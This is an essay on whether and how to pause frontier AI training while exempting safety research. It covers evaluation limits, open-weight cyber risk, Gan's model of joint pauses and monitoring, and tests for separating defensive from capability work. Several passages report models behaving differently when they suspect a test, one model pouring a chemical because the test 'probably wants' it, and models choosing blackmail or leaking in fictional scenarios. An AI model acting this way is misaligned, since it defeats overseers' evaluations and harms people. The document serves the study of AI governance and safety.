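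Carlsmith's picture of restraint makes the objection less serious. He would set standards for each new level of capability and allow the next step when a developer meets them, rather than have one long pause in which people solve alignment once and for all. Findings on today's models would then have to carry over only to slightly stronger ones, and researchers could check them there before going further. But this approach implies that researchers will eventually need new models. Existing models are enough for a good deal of useful work, but nobody knows for how many years.

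The objection matters less for computer security, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. A stronger model may still find flaws that defenders missed.

### Premise 3: threats continue during a pause

A pause on training leaves every existing model in use, and criminals can use them as well as anyone. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (November 2026) reported a finding by Google's threat researchers that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can use existing models to attack anyone who is slow to install it.

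Open-weight models make the problem harder to contain, because anyone can download their weights and no company can take them back. They trail the best closed models by a few months, though estimates depend on what people measure. In the latest estimate, from 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

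Open-weight models seem to be further behind in attacks on computers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag at six to seven months. With that lag, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been expected in October or November 2026, about when Anthropic's records showed 217 repairs.

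Someone who can download a model for free may still lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and that a configuration Mozilla published requires 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader. A small criminal group running its own hardware is therefore further behind than the headline figures suggest, but a government or a large company is not.

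A pause binding on everyone would also keep open-weight developers from going past today's best closed models, so the danger would rise until open models matched those and then level off. But Glasswing shows that defenders are not ready even for today's best models. Algorithms would also keep improving during a pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a frozen frontier in a little more than two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to be slower during a pause, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments.

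The threat so far also looks smaller than the number of flaws suggests. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 were on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. The list misses undetected attacks, but the low count is a reason not to treat every new flaw as an emergency. The premise is strongest when only some companies or countries pause, because open-weight developers elsewhere can then catch up and keep going. Under a universal pause, it holds for the first months, while existing abilities spread, and more weakly after that.

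### Premise 4: nobody can decide when to restart without evaluation

A pause with a fixed end date can end without any evaluation, but reaching that date is not evidence that continuing is safe. If training is to restart because conditions have improved, someone has to show that they have. Within a single country, Carlsmith would have each developer submit a safety case to a regulator that is not building AI. A safety case is a structured argument that the developer's next step is safe, and test results would supply much of the evidence for it.

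Tests prove much less than people tend to want from them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it when asked in a different way. When testers first measured how often GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common kind of software flaw, it succeeded 5% of the time. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% with several. A regulator who relied on the first result would have judged that the model posed almost no risk on this task.

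Evaluators are even worse at predicting the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and a decision to restart training depends on such predictions. Developers hope to see a mild form of a dangerous ability before the dangerous form arrives, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that the two could appear at once, or too close together for a test to fall between them. Waiting to test the finished model may not help, because a misaligned system could do serious damage while its developer was still training it or using it internally.

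Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being in a test so often that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced such suspicions in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The paper also describes an attempt by OpenAI to train models out of covert behaviour, which made the behaviour rarer but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of them may therefore have behaved well only because they suspected a test.

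How much this distorts results is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, compared runs in which a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test with runs in which it didn't. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the runs that mentioned a test were unsafe, against 39% of the others. That fits the worry that models are more careful when they think they are being observed, but an obviously dangerous request could also cause both the suspicion and a refusal. In one run, the model guessed that it was in a simulation, considered refusing, and poured a chemical anyway because the test "probably wants the pour done". Overall, *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes.

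Evaluation is still needed, though it can justify a pause more firmly than it can justify resuming training. One demonstration of a dangerous ability is enough to keep a pause in place, but even a hundred failures to find one are only part of the case for ending it. Regulators would also need good security, monitoring of the training run, and a next step small enough that a mistake would not be catastrophic. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends that, once there is evidence that a model behaves differently when tested, any claim of safety be narrowed to what the tests can support.

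A pause stops the models from changing, which gives evaluators time they rarely have to study them. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, better methods and more work revealed ability that the first testers had missed. With a year to study the same models, evaluators could find much of what early tests miss, and could design tests that are harder for models to recognise as tests. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if they had better access to it than any attacker, for example to a version without safeguards or one fine-tuned to bring out hidden abilities. Testers would lose that advantage in access if someone stole the weights, and they don't have it with open-weight models.

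### Premise 5: exempting the work gains more than it costs

Critics of exemptions worry about what happens when a pause ends. An exemption keeps skilled teams together and large clusters running, and it lets the teams learn more about how models work. Whoever leaves the agreement first can then start training almost at once, with better methods. *We're not ready*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about a partial pause that bans large training runs but allows better post-training, better algorithms and more hardware. When such a pause ended, progress could be far faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race could be more intense.

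The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence is likely to be fatal, would allow much less work to continue. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), restricts research as well as training, so that AI cannot keep advancing through better algorithms. The institute acknowledges in the draft that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and hopes to limit the restriction's reach outside AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it calls a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction.

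Some people go further and doubt that the exempted research would achieve anything. According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that solving alignment requires people more intelligent than today's geniuses, and that humanity should use a pause to enhance human intelligence first. If they are right, exempting alignment research gains almost nothing and still has its drawbacks in speed and secrecy.

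Carlsmith disagrees, mainly because he doubts that a pause can last that long. Governments change, other countries may never join, and inspectors would struggle to detect secret work on algorithms. He thinks a pause could realistically last a few years, but not several decades. Biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, so the pause would end before the enhanced researchers could do much. If nobody had worked on alignment in the meantime, developers would start again knowing no more about it than when they stopped. He also suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a pause with no serious plan for ending it.

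Much of this disagreement is about how long a pause can last. Over thirty years, small improvements in algorithms add up until a modest cluster could train something dangerous, so it makes sense to restrict the research that produces them. Over three years, those improvements matter less relative to the alignment work that would be lost. The longest delay announced in 2026 was measured in weeks, so even a pause of a few years looks ambitious. That favours Carlsmith's position, but only for exemptions whose limits inspectors can enforce. As he notes, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years under a treaty with no effective way to check compliance.

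How much defensive work prepares a laboratory for a race also depends on the kind of work. Patching hospital software hardly helps it prepare. The automated researchers could help more, because they improve whatever score they are given, and someone could replace the deception benchmark with one for programming. Where to draw the line between these kinds of work is a separate problem, but the difference means nobody can judge this premise for "safety research" as a whole.

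### Running existing models and training new ones

The argument is strong for inference on existing models. Finding and repairing software flaws, testing frozen models and studying how they behave are all useful ways to spend the pause. Much of this work defends against models people already have, including open-weight ones, so there is reason to do it now whether or not its findings carry over to stronger models, which is disputed. The main risk is that the same inference can drive agents that do capability research, so the exemption needs limits on what those agents may do.

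Exempting small training runs from the pause needs more justification. Chen and colleagues had to change weights to test their methods, and evaluators sometimes must too. The case for exempting such runs depends on two assumptions, that lessons from small or existing models will help with the next ones and that a compute limit can keep the runs from growing into something other than defensive work. The evidence for the first assumption is encouraging but covers only small steps between models.

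The case for exempting new frontier training rests on a different claim, that existing models are not enough. Glasswing and the automated researchers don't support that claim, since both show how much people can do with the models they have. Someone arguing for the exemption would need to name a safety question that researchers can answer only with a stronger model, and explain why the answer is worth creating that model during a pause. They would have to make this argument before anyone could evaluate how dangerous the model would be.

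## A model of a pause with and without safety research

How much of a pause's benefit would be lost by stopping safety research depends on how fast that research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes a rate and works out the consequences, first for a country that pauses alone and then for two rivals that pause together. In Gan's main example, a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe far more with well-funded safety research than without it, though much of that difference follows from the assumptions.

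### Plan A, the scenario behind the model

Gan offers the model as a test for agreements like Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

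Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would also have to publish their model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

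Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario assumes governments do what its authors advise. He also said he may regret that nothing important happens in it until the deal with China. He thinks China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already adopted a good version of the rules at home. The project sketched such rules in August in *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan takes several of the model's main inputs from a worked example there.

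### From computing power to danger

The model follows a leading developer through a "takeoff period". Capability (F) runs from 0, when AI can do all the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The developer divides its computing power among customers (share i), capability research (share x) and safety research (share s), so i + x + s = 1. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research.

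The 5% is an assumption, though it is close to the one published figure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026.

More research compute makes capability rise faster, but quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. Better models also speed up research, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast. The total stock of computing power doubles every six months, regardless of how the developer uses it. At full speed the whole period takes 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three months.

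The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already:

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed of F)] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use, because every month gives it more chances to do harm. The next term, k(F), is the danger of each step up in capability, when a developer trains a model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying k(F) by the monthly increase in F gives a monthly danger. During a pause F stops rising, so only h(F) remains.

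S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is the constant 2.718. The factor e^(−S) starts at 1 and shrinks as knowledge grows, so that every 0.69 added to S halves both dangers at every capability level from then on. Each month S grows by 0.086 × y(s), where

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by studying models its customers already use. The rest depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, again with diminishing returns. At the usual 5% share, y equals 1.

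Suppose development stops for 12 months. If the developer gives safety research no compute, y is 0.5 and S grows by 0.086 × 0.5 × 12, or about 0.52. Since e^(−0.52) is about 0.60, the hazard at any given capability falls to about 60% of what it was. If the developer instead moves the whole 50% research share into safety, s becomes 0.55.

| Share of compute for safety | y(s) | Knowledge gained in 12 months | Hazard left at a given capability |
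|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 55% | 2.16 | 2.23 | 11% |

The first and last rows are calculated from the formula, and the middle row comes from Gan. Eleven times the usual compute only slightly more than doubles the rate of learning. Under the formula, the first 5% of compute reduces the remaining hazard by 24 percentage points, and the next 50% reduces it by only another 25. If real returns follow roughly this shape, a pause that exempted even a small amount of safety research would keep about half of the benefit.

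### A pause while a rival races on

Gan then adds a rival country that is six months behind, does not pause, and builds safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. Either country can cause a catastrophe, and the outcome depends heavily on how the race ends. In the main version, the first country to reach the top of the capability scale ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI to defend against the other's. In the second version, each country remains a danger until it reaches the top itself.

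| What the leader does | Catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe if both run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Does not pause | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months, research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |

The pause without safety research achieves so little because faster progress after the restart leaves the developer less time to learn. Suppose the pause begins at the start of the takeoff period. Computing power quadruples during the year, so the developer then covers the whole capability scale in about 11 months instead of 18. It gains 0.52 units of knowledge during the pause and 0.97 afterwards, a total of just under 1.5, compared with about 1.55 for a developer that never paused. It is therefore no better prepared at the top of the scale, where most of the danger lies, and benefits mainly from spending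 less time at each level. With safety research funded during the pause, it would finish with about 3.2 units.

In the second version, safety research during the leader's pause hardly helps, because the rival carries on to the end with less safety knowledge. If the rival's own safety research were as productive as the leader's normally is, a leader's pause with safety research would bring the probability down to 62% instead of 94%. The probability would be lower still, at 47%, if the rival kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A country pausing alone therefore has a reason to publish its safety findings so that even a rival it fears can use them.

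A pause that allows safety research is harder to check than one that doesn't. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out what a regulator would have to observe in each case. If all compute must serve customers, the regulator has to confirm that none of it trains or improves models. If safety research continues, the regulator has to confirm that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the safety compute is really used for safety research.

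The leader also can't pause alone for more than about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. Two countries that act together can pause for longer, and both do safety research in the meantime. In the main version, a joint pause of 12 months brings the probability to 27%, 24 months to 7%, and 36 months to 2.3%. In the second version, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves it at 79%, because the rival eventually resumes advancing with too little safety knowledge.

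### The response window

A joint pause lasts only if each country can respond in time when the other cheats. The response window is the time between the start of a rival's secret programme and the moment the rival catches up. At the start of Gan's example it is 12 months, twice the rival's lag. About 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from copying what the leader has already discovered. As the rival approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

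The window shrinks even if both countries keep the agreement. Neither model improves, so the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power from its first day and closes the gap faster. The window falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of compliance and to 5.7 after two years. An inspector who compared only the two countries' models would miss the change. Growth in computing power causes it, so if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in Gan's example would last about 11 months instead of 19. A treaty that also froze the stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking.

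Gan uses a simple game to work out when the agreement fails. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which falls to 2.5 when p is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To be safe from a breakout even if deterrence failed, a government would need much better monitoring.

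As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that one-in-three chance, so monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would no longer pay for it.

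Requiring the rival to match the leader's safety research, and verifying that it does, can extend the agreement. This makes cooperation more valuable, though it does not lengthen the window. In a simulated 36-month pause, matched research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk that governments in the game attach to a joint pause, taking it from 10% to 6.8%. The value of cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more to prevent it. A window of 5.4 months is then enough, and the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

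Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, moving the date to month 31.8. This is the latest possible date in the game, because the pause is due to end after 36 months and, from month 31.8 on, a cheating rival could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

None of these dates is near the five years of Plan A's pause. They don't apply directly to Plan A, because Gan's example stops development at the start of the takeoff period and Plan A stops it near the end. Plan A's openness about research would probably also narrow the gap between the two countries, which shortens the window. A rival six months behind the leader, with the same computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at Gan's assumed price for monitoring. But openness might also make monitoring cheaper, and at half that price these two countries could at least begin an agreement.

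### How much rests on the assumptions

The benefit of safety research is an input to the model, so the model provides no evidence that current safety research helps much. The AI Futures Project had supposed, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that a system of outside risk assessment could reduce it to about 40%. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research and chose the 0.086 to fit.

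By the same formula, if safety research were a tenth as productive, moving the research share to safety during a 12-month pause would leave 80% of the hazard at a given capability, and having no dedicated safety compute would leave 95%. In Gan's paper on compute allocation, if safety research produces no knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research increases the danger, because the developer then spends longer at each risky capability level.

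The model's treatment of speed is more questionable. In the equation, the danger of moving up the capability scale depends on how far a developer goes, not how fast, so a quick restart does no harm in itself. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so after a 36-month pause the leading developer climbs from the bottom of the scale to the top in 3.6 months instead of 18.

Nobody could test the safety methods developed during the pause on stronger models until those models existed, and such a fast restart would leave little time to do it. *We're not ready* warned about this kind of restart. Gan's figures for long pauses are therefore probably too optimistic, unless developers restart slowly.

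Gan describes the other inputs as illustrative, and the dates depend on them heavily.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
| Two months' delay before a country can restart | 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as computing power grows | 12.4 |
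| A takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Risks taken from the takeoff scenario itself | 10.4, and not before 6.1 |

The last row depends on whether a country's threat to restart is credible. The governments in the game think a race between them carries a 40% risk, but in the takeoff scenario it carries 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, so the research helps enforce the agreement as well as reduce risk.

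The game also treats being overtaken by a rival as a decisive loss. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months while its rival cheats still reaches the top of the scale first. The response window matters as much as Gan suggests only if a temporary lead is very valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

Finally, safety research in the model never speeds up capability. The AI Futures Project doubts that the two separate so neatly, and in its own projections it assumed that giving 25% of compute to safety would advance capability as much as giving another 5% to capability research. Applying the same one-fifth leak to Gan's well-funded pause gives a startling result. The 55% share for safety would act like an 11% share for capability research, and because of the diminishing returns, capability would rise at about 47% of full speed. Over the 12 months,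 the developer would make as much progress as it normally makes in the first six or seven months of the takeoff period. (This too is arithmetic, and the square root in the formula may exaggerate what a small amount of compute can do.)

With a leak of that size, the danger of training stronger models would return during the pause, and the gap between the two countries would no longer be fixed. Matched safety research could then shorten an agreement, because each country would be funding work that brought its own breakout closer. Gan's result of 25.5 months holds only if safety research does not change the rival's catch-up time.

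## Where defensive research ends and capability research begins

The one-fifth leak is the AI Futures Project's working assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. Any such figure would be an average over very different projects, so an exemption needs a test that sorts individual projects, preferably before they start.

Defensive research is hard to separate from capability research because some of it is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both a protective aim and a dangerous one. In biology, for example, researchers may make a virus more contagious to learn which mutations to watch for, and the fear is that someone else will misuse the results. During a training pause, dual-use results can cause problems even if nobody misuses them. A laboratory that studies why its model deceives people may also learn how to train a stronger model, and it will still have that knowledge when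 the pause ends.

### The alignment method that made chatbots useful

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to what they wanted. They trained a model on the answers to predict people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train the robot to behave in ways that the model scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

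In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI reported that this reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute for the largest version, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November, and a commercial race followed.

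Whether RLHF made the models more capable depends on what counts as capability. It made GPT-3 slightly worse on several standard benchmarks, and OpenAI had to mix in some ordinary pretraining to recover most of the loss. A regulator looking only at those scores would have seen a safety method that slightly reduced performance. But RLHF also made the models more useful, which brought in customers and investment.

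Developers also learned how to run reinforcement learning on large language models, and have since used it for mathematics and programming, with automatic graders instead of human judges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training. RLHF was an early source of these improvements but accounts for only part of them.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human feedback, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly, because simpler methods such as imitating good answers would have made the models nearly as useful. He may well be right about 2022, but the argument is weaker during a pause, when rivals have stopped too and nobody else is about to make the same discovery.

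### What safety scores measure

A laboratory might try to show that its work is defensive by pointing to better results on a safety benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely such results track general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. The score is the first principal component, the weighted sum of test results that captures the most variation between models (here about 71%). They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

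| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
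| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The top four safety benchmarks track general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test would, since capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could raise its score on any of the four by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of conduct often don't.

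The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject in separating defensive research from capability research. Ren and colleagues measured calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) in two ways on the same language test. One measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 20.1% correlation.

These figures show that a rising safety score is poor evidence that a project was defensive. They compare finished models, so they do not measure how any research project affected capability. The low correlations are also less certain than the high ones, because with 26 models a correlation of 30% can arise by chance.

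Later work gives more reason for caution about small samples. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and says which are unsafe. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. For the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless, the correlation was only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the team had tested nine models. The official score also had a more basic flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

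Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. This fits the result on sycophancy and suggests that good conduct requires separate work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general scaling would predict. So some safety work has different effects from capability work, though a benchmark's name is not a reliable way to identify it.

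### Five tests for an exemption

The simplest rule exempts work whose stated purpose is safety. The law on biological and chemical weapons also relies on purpose. For AI, this rule would wrongly allow capability research that has a plausible safety rationale. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes two such rationales: that researchers must improve abilities such as reasoning to study long-term safety problems, and that a team with the purest motives must stay ahead of its rivals. Work can advance capabilities even when the safety rationale is sincere, as it was for the people who developed RLHF. The rule would also wrongly block protective work done for other reasons and penalise researchers who admit to mixed aims.

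A limit on compute is easier to apply, but it would let through a lot of small-scale capability research. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop, according to an investigation cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would begin requiring approval.

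Compute limits do hinder the later stage of research, when developers have to test their ideas at scale. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A laboratory under a compute limit could spend a pause collecting promising ideas but could not find out which of them work. The limits should not block safety researchers, but they do, because safety methods also need testing at scale.

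A regulator could instead publish a list of approved techniques and forbid the rest. Of the five tests, only this one would have stopped RLHF in 2017, because the technique was new. It would also stop every other new safety method until someone approved it. The automated alignment researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed 1,601 methods, so the queue for approval could be long. The list would still allow capability gains from familiar techniques. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is now standard, and a team with better tasks can use it to train a model that programs better, without inventing a new technique.

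A project's effect on general capability is the criterion closest to the purpose of a pause. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that safety researchers try to improve the ratio of safety to capability, leaving general capability to others. But people learn a project's effect on capability only after the experiment, sometimes years later. Until then, a regulator depends on forecasts, usually by the researchers themselves. Two papers from 2023 include such forecasts in their answers to the same questionnaire on the balance between safety and capability.

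*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal states, says the work mainly improves transparency and control. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) says its researchers deliberately removed all capability ideas from the paper. It also concedes that later efforts to pass its checks could make models more capable, as with any research on evaluation. These statements are candid, but the researchers are assessing their own work, and they still know any ideas they leave out of a paper.

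An effect test lets through work whose capability benefits appear slowly or aren't measured by benchmarks, such as the usefulness RLHF added to models. It also wrongly blocks safety work that improves capability as a side effect, such as a method that makes a model more accurate by stopping it from inventing facts.

Finally, a rule can restrict the work to named, licensed people in monitored facilities. The advantage is that someone is watching when dangerous results turn up. But the staff of leading developers are the most likely to get licences and the best able to do capability research, which a licence alone would not prevent. The rule would also shut out universities, volunteers and others without official standing. Wang and colleagues, for example, all describe themselves as independent researchers, and they found faults in benchmarks that people use to compare the safety of commercial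 models.

### What the draft agreement bans, controls and permits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a rare attempt to put the boundary into legal language. Its Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or would undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- improvements in training that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
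- decentralised training methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would sort all restricted research into controlled research and prohibited research. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist it by funding, teaching, hosting or publishing it.

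Article VIII doesn't place any of the four kinds in either class. A researcher could learn from it that a new training method might be restricted, but not whether working on it would be a crime. The institute's commentary leans towards a ban. It says some algorithmic research "must be prohibited" and that Article VIII bans research into better chip designs. The head of the technical body could also change the boundary immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. Keeping the change after that would need the approval of a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, doesn't settle where the boundary lies in his 2026 paper either.

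Research on specific applications stays legal, and Article VIII encourages it as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. Examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

No article of the treaty gives alignment or interpretability research protected status. The closest provision is in Article IV, on training, which lets the technical body authorize "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out could permit a training run above the treaty's main compute limit, but the body would not have to grant one, and either the United States or China could veto it. Article XIII lets the technical body require tests of models that developers train under the treaty.

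Most interpretability research would be legal by default, because it doesn't improve training. But Article VIII would restrict a new alignment method if it also made general-purpose models significantly more capable, and developers could use the method in a monitored training run only after the technical body had added it to a list of approved techniques. The lack of protection for alignment research is odd, because the institute recommends funding safety research now and suggests that the restrictions might end once alignment research has a years-long record of success. A sentence in Article VIII protecting such research would be easy to add and would clarify what researchers are allowed to do.

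Article IX would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research, which would help with dual use in particular. An interpretability researcher who stumbled on a much cheaper way to train models could then report it securely instead of submitting it to a journal or giving it to an employer's capability team. The article also provides for auditors inside projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research, though checking what researchers do is itself difficult.

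### Seven hard cases

The verdicts below assume a low limit on training compute, a list that contains the common training techniques, and licences for official evaluators and the staff of large developers. The last column is a judgement about what a sensible pause would do.

| Case | Purpose | Compute | Method | Effect | Who and where | Sensible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on an existing model | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows, at least at first | Allows insiders only | Allow |
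| Fine-tuning a model to reveal its full ability | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Allows evaluators | Allow, and lock up the result |
| Training a small model with a deliberate flaw | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks most universities | Allow |
| Training a misuse classifier | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks small developers | Allow |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows vetted users | Allow, with vetting for the strongest models |
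| AI agents doing alignment research | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed |
| Research on decentralised training | Allows, if the stated aim is verification | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Allows inspectors | Disputed |

All seven projects pass both the purpose test and the compute test, so those tests alone can't separate defensive research from capability research here. The compute test would stop versions of these projects that need a large training run, but most don't.

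Interpretability research occasionally contributes to capability research, usually through publication. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. By the end of the year, a Stanford team had used a test task based on induction heads in designing H3, an alternative to the standard language model architecture. Nobody could have predicted this from the original study's plan. Contributions of this kind would be tolerable during a pause, since developers could not try the new architecture at full scale until training resumed.

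Fine-tuning for an evaluation is harder to classify, because the evaluator deliberately raises the model's score. The aim is to bring out ability the model already has, but with enough training the model starts to learn new things, and no one can say exactly where that begins. An effect test would measure only the higher score, which could come from existing ability or new learning. The rule about people and places is more useful here, since evaluators can keep the fine-tuned model inside a secure facility and delete it after the test.

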